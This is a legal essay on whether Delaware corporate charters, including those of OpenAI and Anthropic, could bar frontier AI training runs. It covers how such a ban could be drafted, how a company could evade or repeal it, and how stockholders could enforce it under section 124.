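OpenAI's business now belongs to OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that filed its charter on 28 October 2025, the day Delaware's Attorney General finished her review. The nonprofit that controls it is now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Article III of the PBC's charter adopts the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

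The charter also requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General's Office describes this rule as consistent with section 141(a), which puts the board in charge of a corporation's business unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The rule therefore changes how the board decides, but it doesn't deny the company the power to take any particular action.

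Suppose the board approved a frontier training run because the company needed revenue, and ignored a serious security risk. The directors would have broken the rule and probably breached their duties. But they could have approved the same run after considering only the mission, so the company had the power to carry it out. On Laster's reading of section 124, the fault would lie in how the directors used that power, so the section wouldn't apply.

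The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. It is less clear whether the committee can halt training. Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a contract between the Foundation and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. A large training run could count as such an action. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security" in these provisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

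The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no pushback. In 2026 OpenAI also paused some training and evaluation work under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it can rewrite, as its Astra model approached what the framework calls critical capability in cyber operations. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

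Because the committee's approval right comes from a contract, other stockholders could not use section 124(1) to enforce it, even if it covers training. The Foundation could sue for breach of the contract.

The memorandum doesn't ban training either. It mostly protects the mission and the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in Article III, and the Foundation must give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before approving a change. The Attorney General can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. The company must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the terms apply only to the parties, so a stockholder probably couldn't sue to enforce them.

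The closest OpenAI comes to a conditional ban is a promise in the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 policy statement. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The two Attorneys General had the company adopt the Charter as its principles for pursuing the mission. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and that it isn't there.

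### Anthropic's public benefit

Anthropic's 2021 charter committed the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity. Every later version up to 2024 ends instead with "for the long term benefit of humanity", according to copies obtained from the state (Willison, 2026). AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* lists this clause, in Article III, among the few parts of the document that are not standard corporate drafting.

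Anthropic restated its charter for its public offering in November 2026. The prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes the public benefit in the restated charter as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This is the same in substance as the earlier versions, so the offering doesn't seem to have changed the mission.

This wording is even less useful than OpenAI's to a stockholder who wants to stop a training run, because it makes developing advanced AI part of the company's purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarised the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. A stockholder could claim that a particular run was irresponsible, but the case would then depend entirely on the word "responsibly".

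### Why a mission leaves the power in place

Under section 361, public benefit corporations are subject to the rest of the corporation law except where their own subchapter sets additional or different requirements. Section 124 therefore applies to both companies. A stockholder would have difficulty using it, however, because a mission to benefit humanity is not an express limitation.

Two boards could share such a mission and disagree about a training run. One might think the world is safer if a careful company builds the most capable models, and the other that the race itself is the danger. Anthropic's founders hold a view close to the first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who advised Anthropic on its governance, reports that the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and commercialisation.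 A judge who treated the mission as a limit on power would have to decide which board was right, whereas section 126 only requires a judge to decide whether a corporation is taking deposits.

A stockholder could cite *Oberly* on acts that threaten an organisation's goals. But the justices relied on a charity's limited purpose, and a public benefit corporation is a business. The argument would be somewhat stronger at OpenAI, whose charter removes profit from safety decisions. The stockholder would still have to persuade a court that training a frontier model threatened OpenAI's mission, which the company has always pursued by training such models.

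A charter mission still has more legal force than a slogan. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Experts cited in the article thought Anthropic had nonetheless kept wide leeway in how to measure whether it benefits society.

Stockholders who sue over a public benefit corporation's mission usually do so to enforce section 365(a), which requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less, according to the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*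 (2023). OpenAI is not listed, so plaintiffs would need the full 2%, which was worth about $10 billion in October 2025, when the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion. Anthropic now trades publicly, so $2 million of its stock would be enough. A stockholder needs only one share to sue under section 124(1) to enforce a training ban, because the issue is whether the company had the power to train, not how well its directors balanced competing interests.

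### Which stockholders could sue

If OpenAI's charter did contain a training ban, any stockholder could sue to enforce it. The largest stockholders are Microsoft, with 27%, and the Foundation, with 26%, according to Fortune (2026). The Foundation would probably hear about a forbidden training run early, since Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. The Foundation can also remove the company's directors without going to court.

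The Foundation might still be reluctant to sue. As of September 2026, Kolter was its only director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the decision would fall mostly to people who had helped run the company. The Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion by then, and it will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this arrangement would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed. If the safety committee had approved the run, the company could also invoke the rule in *Goodman* that a stockholder who takes part in an ultra vires act cannot challenge it later.

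Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which Anthropic describes in its prospectus.

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
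| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of the majority of the board |

Section 124(1) doesn't require voting shares, so a holder of any of these classes could apparently sue to enforce a training ban. Anthropic planned to issue Class E to all its staff except the founders. If employees hold those shares in their own names, an engineer working on a banned training run could ask a court to stop it.

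The company might argue that holders of Classes E, F and T have nothing to lose because their shares carry no economic rights. But the statute doesn't require a financial loss, and the holders' lack of a financial claim may make it easier to show harm that money cannot repair.

The Trust seems the natural plaintiff. Its trustees must use their powers to further the company's mission as well as its profits. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain key board actions. If a training run counted as such an action, they might learn of it in time to sue. They probably could not bring a balancing suit on their own, since the Trust holds few shares and those have hardly any market value.

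But a lawsuit would not fit the Trust's role as Anthropic describes it. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic gives the example of ensuring that leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks, which the Trust would do by choosing directors.

That kind of influence can fail under pressure. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalled that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. A suit under section 124(1) doesn't depend on the board or other stockholders, but it requires a ban to enforce.

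### A list of permitted businesses

Section 101(b) of the Delaware Code lets founders form a corporation for "any lawful business or purposes", so they can choose a narrow one. A company that never intended to build frontier models might adopt this clause:

> The Corporation's only purpose is to develop, license and support software for hospitals.

The word "only" is essential because without it the company could call hospital software one purpose among several. A list of purposes ending with "and any other lawful business" would restrict nothing, like the long objects clauses British lawyers once drafted.

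If the company trained a frontier model and sold banks access to it, that would be outside the clause on any reasonable reading. If it used the same model only to write discharge summaries and schedule operations, the stockholder's case would be much weaker. The clause doesn't mention model size, so the stockholder would have to prove that the model went far beyond anything a hospital needed, and the company's engineers would know more about that than anyone else in court.

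A list of businesses is therefore better at keeping a company out of the market for frontier AI than at preventing frontier training. It also forbids some harmless activities. This company would have to determine whether a dental clinic counts as a hospital before selling its scheduling software to a chain of them.

### "Any lawful act except frontier training"

A general AI company needs room to change its products, so its founders would probably keep the usual all-purpose clause and make one exception:

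> The Corporation may engage in any lawful act or activity except frontier training.

A charter ban on training frontier models is plainly an express limitation, unlike a mission statement, but the word "frontier" is ambiguous. It ordinarily refers to the most capable models, which change every few months. A run that would have produced the world's best model when the founders filed the charter might produce a mediocre one three years later. The company would compare its run with its rivals' current models, and the stockholder would compare it with the models of the filing year, and both readings are reasonable.

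The founders could avoid that dispute with a number. Using the definition in California's SB 53, the clause might become:

> The Corporation has no purpose or power to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

As training grows cheaper, a ban with a fixed numerical threshold would cover more ordinary projects, eventually including models that nobody considered dangerous. Founders might prefer to write "a frontier model as defined in California law", but they would then need to specify whether they meant the law as it stood when they filed the charter or as California later amended it. If they didn't, an amendment could lead to a lawsuit in Delaware over whether the company's powers had changed too.

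If Anthropic added this clause to its charter, the company might argue that it conflicted with the commitment to develop advanced AI. A court would try to reconcile the two, and could easily do so by reading the ban as ruling out only one way of pursuing the company's mission. The company could still develop advanced AI below the limit, or improve its existing models as long as their totals stayed within it.

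### A ban that lasts until a condition is met

Some founders may want a pause, not a permanent ban. The simplest version would be:

> The Corporation has no power to carry out frontier training until it is safe to do so.

Section 102(d) lets most charter provisions depend on "facts ascertainable outside such instrument", as *What are "Facts Ascertainable" Outside of a Corporate Charter?* (2024) explains. The charter must set out "clearly and explicitly" how those facts affect the provision. The facts can include an event or a decision by any person or body, including the corporation. A training ban could therefore end when a treaty comes into force or a named institute publishes a finding.

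"Until it is safe" probably fails this test. The clause doesn't identify who decides or what they must find, and experts disagree about how anyone would know. The consequences of failure are also uncertain. The company can train whatever it likes if the whole clause is invalid, but is left with a permanent ban its founders never wanted if only the condition is invalid. A careful drafter would specify which should happen.

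Founders might instead have the charter refer to a document that already contains detailed conditions, such as the company's safety policy. Laster considered a similar reference in *Seavitt v. N-Able* (2024). N-Able's charter made some of its provisions "subject to" a stockholders' agreement, and Laster rejected the defendants' argument that section 102(d) permitted this. A training ban that was merely "subject to" a safety policy would be open to the same challenge, because the charter would not explain how the policy affected the ban.

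OpenAI's experience with Astra also shows a practical problem. Its Preparedness Framework distinguishes levels of dangerous capability, and the company was supposed to add safeguards for the critical level before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities without adding those safeguards to the framework. If a charter had forbidden further training until the framework's safeguards for critical models were in place, the condition would have referred to safeguards that nobody had written, and the board could have met it by writing weak ones.

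A better clause would name an outside body and state exactly what it has to do:

> The Corporation has no power to carry out frontier training unless, in the twelve months before the run begins, the Institute has published a written finding that the planned run meets the standard in Annex A.

"Unless" is safer here than "until". A ban that lasts "until" the Institute makes a finding might end for good with the first finding, even if the Institute later withdrew it. The clause should also cover what happens if the Institute closes. Otherwise the condition could become impossible to meet, and the pause would accidentally become permanent.

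Who makes the decision could also determine whether section 124 applies. If the company's own board or stockholders decide, the clause looks like a permission requirement, which on Laster's reading falls outside section 124. A clause that requires a treaty or a change in the law is easier to see as a limit on power, because nobody inside the company can bring about either one. A clause that requires a finding by an outside institute falls somewhere between. The company could call the finding another approval, like a vote, and the stockholder would point to the words "has no power". No Delaware court appears to have decided such a case.

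OpenAI's promise to stop and assist could work in the same way, with the ban starting when the condition is met. A court could not easily ascertain whether a rival project is "value-aligned" or "comes close", but a charter could end the company's power to train when the safety committee determines that a project meets that description. This would give the promise legal force, but it would leave the decision to a committee of the Foundation's board. As of September 2026, every member of that committee except its chair also served on the company's board.

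### How a court would read the words

Laster (2024), in *Salama v. Simon*, set out how Delaware judges interpret a charter. They treat it as a contract between the corporation and its stockholders and look first for its plain meaning. That is what a reasonable person in the parties' position would have thought the words meant, not what the founders privately intended. Judges read the document as a whole and try to reconcile its parts. A clause the two sides disagree about is ambiguous only if both of their readings are reasonable.

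The case shows that plain words can mislead. Tilray Brands, which sells cannabis and craft beer, wanted to raise its number of authorised shares. Its charter allowed this by a majority vote of all outstanding shares. A 2023 amendment to the corporation statute had lowered the standard to more votes for than against, unless a charter "expressly" required otherwise. A stockholder argued that Tilray's charter expressly required the higher vote.

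Laster thought both sides' readings of the statute were reasonable, and he turned to its background. Tilray's provision predated the amendment and closely followed a sentence in the statute that let companies dispense with a separate vote by each class of stock. He held that the provision only dispensed with that vote, so the lower standard applied.

A training ban that borrowed SB 53's definition would also be using words written for another purpose. In California, the definition helps determine which developers must follow safety and transparency rules, and it doesn't stop anyone from training. A company might argue from *Salama* that the borrowed words shouldn't prohibit training in its charter either. That argument should fail if the charter states that the corporation "has no power" to do what the definition describes, but it would be harder to rebut if the charter merely mentioned frontier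 models and referred to the California law.

When a charter is ambiguous, courts usually look next at outside evidence, such as early drafts. This evidence helps only if it shows what both sides understood. Someone who buys shares on an exchange takes no part in drafting the charter, so a founder's memo about the intended meaning of "training" would be weak evidence of a shared understanding. In that situation, courts may interpret the term against the party that drafted it.

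That rule would help a stockholder, because reading the ban against the company would make it broader. But Laster noted that the rule has particular force in disputes over voting rights, where judges try to protect stockholders' expectations. A training ban is not a voting right, and most people who buy shares in an AI company presumably expect it to build AI. The company could also argue that because the statute requires limits on an all-purpose clause to be "express", any real doubt should leave its power intact. No Delaware ruling appears to settle which principle would prevail.

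Most disputes would probably be about what counts as training. If a charter banned only "training runs" above 10^26 operations, the parties could disagree about whether the ban covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good answers. Engineers commonly call this training, but SB 53 lists the original training run separately from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company could cite that list to argue that "training run" ordinarily means only the original one. The table compares the "training runs" wording with a clause that counts all the computation used to train a model. The percentages are shares of the 10^26 limit.

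| What the company does | Ban on any "training run" above the limit | Ban that counts all training of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 99% of the limit and stops | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trains a model with 90%, then adds 8% of reinforcement learning and 5% of fine-tuning | Probably allowed | Forbidden once the fine-tuning has used 2% |
| Trains a model with 60%, pauses for a month, then continues with another 60% | Disputed | Forbidden once the second stage has used 40% |
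| Uses 0.01% to fine-tune a model that another developer trained with 200% | Allowed | Disputed |

The company would argue that the month's pause separated two training runs, while the stockholder would argue that it interrupted a single run. Evidence that the company had planned both stages from the start would help the stockholder.

The last row shows a risk for founders who copy SB 53's counting method too literally. Read word for word, the broader clause could stop a small company from modifying a downloaded model at all if someone else had already exceeded the limit in training it. A judge might decide that a reasonable person would understand the ban to cover only the company's own computing, but it would be safer to write that into the charter.

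A training run just under the limit is the easiest case for a judge. If the charter forbids runs of more than 10^26 operations, a company that stops at 99% of that has obeyed it, even if it chose the figure to avoid the ban and the model turns out to be as capable as those the founders feared. A stockholder could argue that this defeats the clause's purpose, but Delaware courts give effect to clear language.

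Under the broader clause, however, that tactic has serious drawbacks. A company that used 99% of the limit on the original run would have only 1% left for all future fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on that model. It would also have little room for error. If the run was on course to exceed the limit, a stockholder who found out in time could ask the court to stop it there.

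## How a company could remove, avoid or outlast a ban

A company that wants to train above the limit in its charter can try to amend the charter first. Founders can make that hard but not impossible, because Delaware law always lets a corporation amend its charter. Laster (2026) explains this in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* and cites lawyers' opinions that treat an "irrepealable" provision as invalid.

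### Repealing the ban

To amend a charter under section 242, the board must first adopt a resolution that declares the amendment advisable and calls for a stockholder vote. The holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must then approve it. Stockholders cannot start this process, so directors who favor a training ban can keep it until the stockholders elect different directors.

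A repeal needs a majority of all outstanding votes, so stockholders who don't vote count against it. If holders of 70% of the votes take part, a repeal needs more than 71% of the votes cast. Section 102(b)(4) lets a charter require a larger majority, even unanimity. If the charter required two-thirds of the outstanding votes, a repeal at the same turnout would need about 95% of the votes cast.

A supermajority requirement lets anyone with a large enough block of shares stop a repeal, including investors who know nothing about AI safety. Founders could instead give a veto to a body they choose, for example by issuing a research institute one preferred share that carries the right to refuse any change to the ban. Section 242 gives a class of stock its own vote on some amendments, mainly those that harm the special rights of its shares. Repealing a training ban would not normally do that, so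 the founders would have to write the veto into the charter. Laster notes that preferred stock often carries vetoes over amendments, and that such a veto can make a charter practically unamendable without a particular stockholder's consent.

The founders of Goosehead Insurance had a similar veto by contract. Under a 2018 agreement, the company needed its pre-IPO owners' approval to amend its charter or enter a material new line of business, as long as those owners held at least 10% of the stock. A stockholder sued after Goosehead appointed the founders' son chief financial officer in September 2022 and the share price fell more than 21% in a day.

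The settlement kept the veto over charter amendments, but the board can now proceed without approval if it reasonably determines that its duties to the company and its stockholders require it. Such an exception would seriously weaken a veto that protected a training ban. A board losing customers to better models could decide that its duties required repealing the ban, and the institute would have to go to court to dispute that decision.

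A company can also change its charter through a merger, which a veto over "amendments" might not cover. In 1936 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company could not use a charter amendment to cancel dividends that had built up on its preferred stock. Four years later the court let a company cancel such dividends through a merger. Delaware judges generally test a transaction under the section of the statute that the company used, even if another section would not have allowed the same result. A company might therefore merge into a new corporation whose charter has no ban. Founders who want the veto to last should extend it to mergers.

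OpenAI and Anthropic have no ban to repeal, but their voting arrangements show who would decide whether to repeal one. The OpenAI Foundation's right to approve changes to the mission would probably also protect a ban in the same article of the charter, but it might not protect a ban elsewhere in the charter. The Foundation could still protect that one indirectly, because it appoints and can remove the directors who would have to propose the repeal. Its 26% of the shares would not block a repeal that needed an ordinary majority, but if votes followed shareholdings, it would be just enough to block one that needed three-quarters of the votes.

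At Anthropic, if repealing a ban counted as a general matter, the co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes, could approve or block the repeal on their own. But they could not start the process, because the board must propose the amendment and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The co-founders and the directors chosen by the Trust would both have to agree to adopt a ban, and either group could then prevent its repeal.

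A company could also repeal its ban after a stockholder sued. It would then have the power to train, and the court would have no unauthorised act to stop. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* (2026), a company changed its by-laws and made a new agreement with its majority pre-flotation owner during a lawsuit over the pre-flotation owners' consent rights. The stockholder's lawyers could still seek a fee, because those changes had given stockholders some of what the stockholder had sued for. Repealing a training ban would give the suing stockholder the opposite of what they wanted, so a fee seems unlikely.

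### Training through another company

A company can also leave the ban in place and have a subsidiary do the training. Suppose the company's charter provides that "the Corporation has no power to carry out frontier training". The company forms a subsidiary with the usual all-purpose clause. The subsidiary is a separate corporation with its own charter, so it has the power to train the model.

The Delaware Code gives the parent company an express power for almost every step. Section 122(10) lets it set up and manage "other corporations of any type or kind". Section 123 lets it buy and vote shares in any other corporation, whatever that corporation does. The parent can also guarantee the subsidiary's computing bills, because section 122(13) treats a guarantee that helps a wholly owned subsidiary's business as necessary or convenient to the parent's own business.

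A joint project with another company is riskier. Section 122(11) lets a corporation take part with others in any "transaction, undertaking or arrangement" that it "would have power to conduct by itself". If a company lacks the power to train a frontier model alone, this wording does not give it the power to train one with a chip maker.

But section 122(11) also lets a corporation participate in "any corporation, partnership, limited partnership, joint venture or other association of any kind", and it is unclear whether the condition applies to those too. The grammar slightly favours the company, because "or in" starts a new phrase and people do not usually speak of conducting a corporation. On the other hand, it would be odd if a company had no power to train jointly under a simple contract but gained that power once the partners called their project a joint venture. A company could mostly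 avoid this dispute by putting the project in a separate corporation and relying on section 123.

The parent and the subsidiary have to be separate in practice. If the parent's engineers train the model on the parent's chips, and the subsidiary does little more than sign the contracts, a stockholder could argue that the parent is doing the training itself. A court would then look at who employed the engineers, who controlled the computers and who decided to start the training run.

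If the subsidiary really does the training, the parent's stockholders will find it harder to stop, because section 124(1) lets a stockholder sue "the corporation" and they own no shares in the subsidiary. Copying the ban into the subsidiary's charter would not help much, because its only stockholder would be the parent that had ordered the training.

Founders can deal with this in the parent's charter. The 2014 agreement in the *Moelis* case restricted new lines of business begun by "the Company or any of its Subsidiaries or Controlled Affiliates", if they required more than $20 million. A training ban could use a similar approach:

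> The Corporation has no power to carry out frontier training, to cause or permit any entity it controls to do so, or to finance or guarantee frontier training by anyone else.

The subsidiary would keep its power to train, but a court could order the parent not to direct the run or pay for it. An objection that section 123 lets the parent own and finance whatever companies it likes looks weak, because section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to limit corporate powers. Companies' best argument for treating the powers in section 122 as fixed also relies on the phrase "whether or not so provided in the certificate of incorporation", which section 123 lacks.

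The broader clause could prevent an AI company from investing in a developer it did not control, and would require a cloud provider to check whether extending credit to a customer counted as financing a training run. But a ban on the parent alone may accomplish nothing if the parent is only a holding company. The only material asset of Goosehead's listed company, for example, is its controlling interest in the limited liability company that runs the insurance business.

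### Work for a government

Section 122(12) gives every corporation the power to do any lawful business that its board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority". If the U.S. Department of Defense hired a company to train a frontier model for defending military networks, the board could easily make that finding. The section doesn't require a war, an emergency or a formal request. Because the finding is left to the board, a judge would probably ask whether the directors made it honestly rather than whether the judge agreed with it.

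It is more doubtful that this power would survive an express ban. A company could again rely on the opening words of section 122, but if those words only set a default, a charter can remove this power like any other. Section 122(12) also lacks the word "notwithstanding", which the 1967 wartime power contained. The legislature still uses that word to make one provision override another, as in section 122(18), which begins with "Notwithstanding § 141(a)".

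The stockholder therefore seems to have the better argument against a company with an express ban, although that argument rests only on the statute's wording. Section 122(12) would be more useful to a company whose charter only lists its permitted businesses. The hospital software company could claim that it has a default power to help a government, because its founders never thought to remove that power. The word "lawful" probably wouldn't stop it, because it most naturally refers to the general law, not the company's own charter.

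Even if the power survives, it would not cover every training run with a government customer. A company might train a general model for banks and retailers and also sell access to a federal agency. Selling to the agency may aid the government, but the training mainly serves the company's ordinary business. A board might even find that any American frontier model aids the government by keeping the country ahead of its rivals. Almost every American developer could make that finding, so a judge would have good reason to require a connection to the work of a particular public body.

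A genuine government contract could still weaken a ban permanently. Once the company had trained a model for the Department of Defense, a ban that covered only training would not stop it from selling the same model commercially. But fine-tuning the model for commercial customers such as banks would not aid the government, and even a small amount could violate a ban that counted all the computation used on a model.

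Founders can settle most of this in advance. They could state that the ban applies "including to business under section 122(12)". Or they could permit government work on strict terms, such as a written request from a federal agency and a promise that nobody else will use the model.

### Void, voidable and *Moelis*

A company that trains without first removing or avoiding the ban may still defeat a suit if its stockholders wait too long to bring it. Whether it can raise this defense, called laches, depends on how the Delaware Supreme Court's January 2026 ruling in *Moelis* distinguishes voidable acts from void ones.

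In the 2014 agreement, Moelis & Company promised that its board would get the consent of its founder's holding company before taking eighteen kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting an annual budget and amending the charter. The pension fund that sued argued that such restrictions broke section 141(a) because Moelis had put them in a contract instead of its charter. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, the Court of Chancery rejected Moelis's defence that the fund had sued too late, reasoning that laches could not save void provisions and that the agreement was in any case "an ongoing statutory violation".

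The justices reversed on both grounds without deciding whether the agreement broke section 141(a). They asked whether the fund had shown that the bank had "no lawful means" of making the same arrangements. Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that the bank could have put the same restrictions in its charter and the fund had found no mandatory rule against this. The provisions were therefore voidable at most.

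The court took the idea from *Nevins v. Bryan* (2005), in which a company had elected directors at a special meeting on two days' notice, although its by-laws required ten. The company could have held the same election with proper notice, so the election was voidable. Laster thought *Nevins* was "a weak foundation" for a general test, because the company had broken only a procedural rule in its by-laws and stockholders can waive notice. He still welcomed the result, because declaring one act void can undo later acts that depend on it.

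Law professor Ann Lipton found the court's reasoning "unsatisfying" because it did not distinguish between the different ways of creating veto rights, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits*. Her objection is especially strong for a training ban, because repealing the ban requires a vote and a public filing, and a company that starts the training run without repealing the ban avoids both.

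In *Dollens*, the case about Goosehead, Laster had to decide whether he could approve a settlement that left some of the founders' vetoes in place, because no court could validate them if they were void. The Delaware Supreme Court had just reversed his rulings in *Moelis*, and he concluded that its new test applied to corporate acts generally, not only to agreements with stockholders. The lawful alternative also doesn't have to produce the same result, as long as it comes close. He approved the settlement.

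One of the older cases Laster also reconsidered resembles a breach of a training ban. STAAR Surgical's board gave its chief executive preferred stock with extra votes in return for his guarantee of the company's debts. The company's charter did not authorise the board to attach voting rights to that stock, and in 1990 the Delaware Supreme Court held the rights void. Laster wrote that the case would now be decided differently, because STAAR could have amended its charter to allow the voting rights.

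No court appears to have applied this reasoning to a forbidden line of business. If it applies, a training run that breaks a ban is voidable, because an amendment could have lifted the ban first. A veto over amendments probably wouldn't change this, because the test in *Moelis* is whether the law would have allowed the alternative, not whether the company would have won the vote.

However, the *Moelis* opinion also contains a sentence that favours the stockholder. Laster quotes the justices as writing that void acts include those "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter", if nobody could reasonably infer authority for them. A flat ban on frontier training fits that description much better than STAAR's charter, which was merely silent about voting rights. The two parts of the opinion are hard to reconcile. If a possible amendment were enough to rescue a prohibited act, the sentence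 would never apply, because a company can always amend its charter.

A judge could reconcile them by limiting the test to arrangements that a company could have added to a silent charter. Acts that the charter expressly forbade would remain void. But treating those acts as void would conflict with the validity rule in section 124, so they are more likely voidable. A stockholder who sues under section 124(1) is asking for an injunction, so a judge would probably consider any unreasonable delay whether the act was void or voidable.

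If the charter allows frontier training but requires permission for it, such as a two-thirds vote, there is less doubt that a run without that permission would be voidable. Delaware courts describe voidable acts as ones that the corporation has the power to do but has not properly authorised.

Founders might hope to rule out a laches defense by writing that any training run in breach of the ban "shall be void". The Delaware Supreme Court gave great weight to similar words in a limited liability company's agreement in *CompoSecure v. CardUX* (2018). Laster notes that the General Assembly has since made it possible to cure acts that are void under such contract terms. In a corporation's charter, the clause would also have to overcome section 124.

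### Whether each run restarts the clock

The result in *Moelis* depended on when the three-year limit began to run, because the justices presumed that a delay beyond that limit harms the defendant. DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) describes three ways to determine when the period starts. A discrete act starts the period once, even if its effects last for years. For a continuing wrong, the period doesn't start until the wrong ends. Under separate accrual, each wrong in a series starts its own period.

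The pension fund argued that the agreement was a continuing wrong for as long as it restricted the board. The justices treated the signing in 2014 as a discrete act and the later restrictions as its "ongoing effects or implications". The three-year period had expired almost six years before the fund sued.

Repeated training runs fit separate accrual better because each run requires a new decision and new spending, and breaks the ban again. The *BRP* case gives this some support. Ruby Wagner sued more than three years after BRP signed its agreement, and she conceded that *Moelis* defeated her challenge to the agreement's terms. She argued that she had also challenged how the company applied them. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this because her complaint did not allege that anyone had ever exercised a consent right. The court didn't decide what would have happened if someone had, but its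 order suggests that a later use of a right can raise a separate claim.

A company would look for an earlier discrete act from which to count the three years. If its board had approved in 2027 a programme of five training runs, the company would call each later run an effect of that decision. Reed Smith quotes the justices' explanation that the fund's complaint focused more on how Moelis had adopted the provisions than on any wrongful act within the three years. A stockholder who sues in 2031 should therefore challenge that year's run rather than the programme.

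The table applies these rules to an imaginary company whose charter forbids frontier training but not the release of a frontier model. It assumes that the stockholders know about each event when it happens.

| Event | Does a new three-year period probably start? | Can an injunction still stop that training? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027: the company signs a five-year computing contract for frontier runs | Yes, for a challenge to the contract | Yes |
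| June to September 2027: first run | Yes, for a claim about this run | Only until September 2027 |
| January 2028: the company releases the model | No, because the release is an effect of the first run | No |
| January to April 2031: second run | Yes, for a claim about this run | Only until April 2031 |

A training run usually takes months, so a stockholder who wants to stop one has far less than three years to do so. The three-year period matters more for long computing contracts and for damages claims against directors.

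Suing early has its own risk, because a court might find the claim unripe, meaning premature. Moelis also raised this defence against the fund, but the justices did not rule on it, according to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. A company that had signed a computing contract but not started training could try the same defence. The stockholder would have a good answer, since section 124(1) covers unauthorised acts that "are to be" performed under a contract.

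Secrecy could help a stockholder who sues late, because Delaware courts sometimes pause the period for suing while a plaintiff has no reasonable way to discover the wrong. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* points out that Moelis had disclosed its agreement in the prospectus for its public offering and again in later filings, so the fund could hardly claim that it hadn't known. If a developer hid a 2027 training run until 2029, a stockholder would have a much better case for a pause than the fund had.

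A company might also argue that stockholders accepted that it could train when they watched the first run without objecting. This defence, called acquiescence, is equitable, like laches. It might work against a large investor who knew about the first run and welcomed the profits, but it seems weak against someone who bought shares afterwards.

### Ratifying a run afterwards

If a forbidden training run is voidable rather than void, Delaware stockholders can approve it afterward, which the Ashbury company's shareholders could not do for their railway contract. Laster notes that the company itself must invoke the procedures in sections 204 and 205, and that they apply only to something it tried to do.

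A training run that lacked a required vote should qualify for ratification under section 204, but one that broke a flat ban might not, because the section does not cover acts beyond the corporation's power. The company could rely on the 2018 amendments to argue that any Delaware corporation has the power to train an AI model. A stockholder would reply that this corporation's charter had removed that power.

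Ratification would add little protection for the model or the computing contract, since section 124 already keeps them valid. It could help the directors more. Laster points out that a stockholder vote can clear directors even of conduct that might count as disloyal, if they fully disclose it. Many stockholders might vote in favour after a profitable training run, which would make a damages claim under section 124(2) harder to win. But the ban would stay in the charter, so the company would still need an amendment under section 242 before its next run.

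## Why Delaware courts rarely grant this relief

No stockholder appears to have won an injunction under section 124(1) in Delaware since the General Assembly enacted it in 1967. The known cases suggest that this is because hardly anyone has sued, rather than because judges have rejected many such suits. The lack of injunctions is therefore probably only weak evidence about how a good claim would fare, and it should worry a stockholder trying to enforce a training ban less than a long record of rejections would.

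### Two rulings since 1967

Only two Delaware opinions are known to have decided what section 124 covers.

| Case | What the plaintiffs wanted | Who relied on section 124 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SEPTA v. Volgenau* (2012) | A ruling that a completed merger was invalid, and damages from the directors | The defendants | The attack on the merger failed, and the claim against the directors failed a year later |
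| *Carsanaro v. Bloodhound* (2013) | A ruling that a reverse stock split and preferred stock were void, and compensation for unfair deals | The defendants | Section 124 did not apply, and the main claims went ahead |

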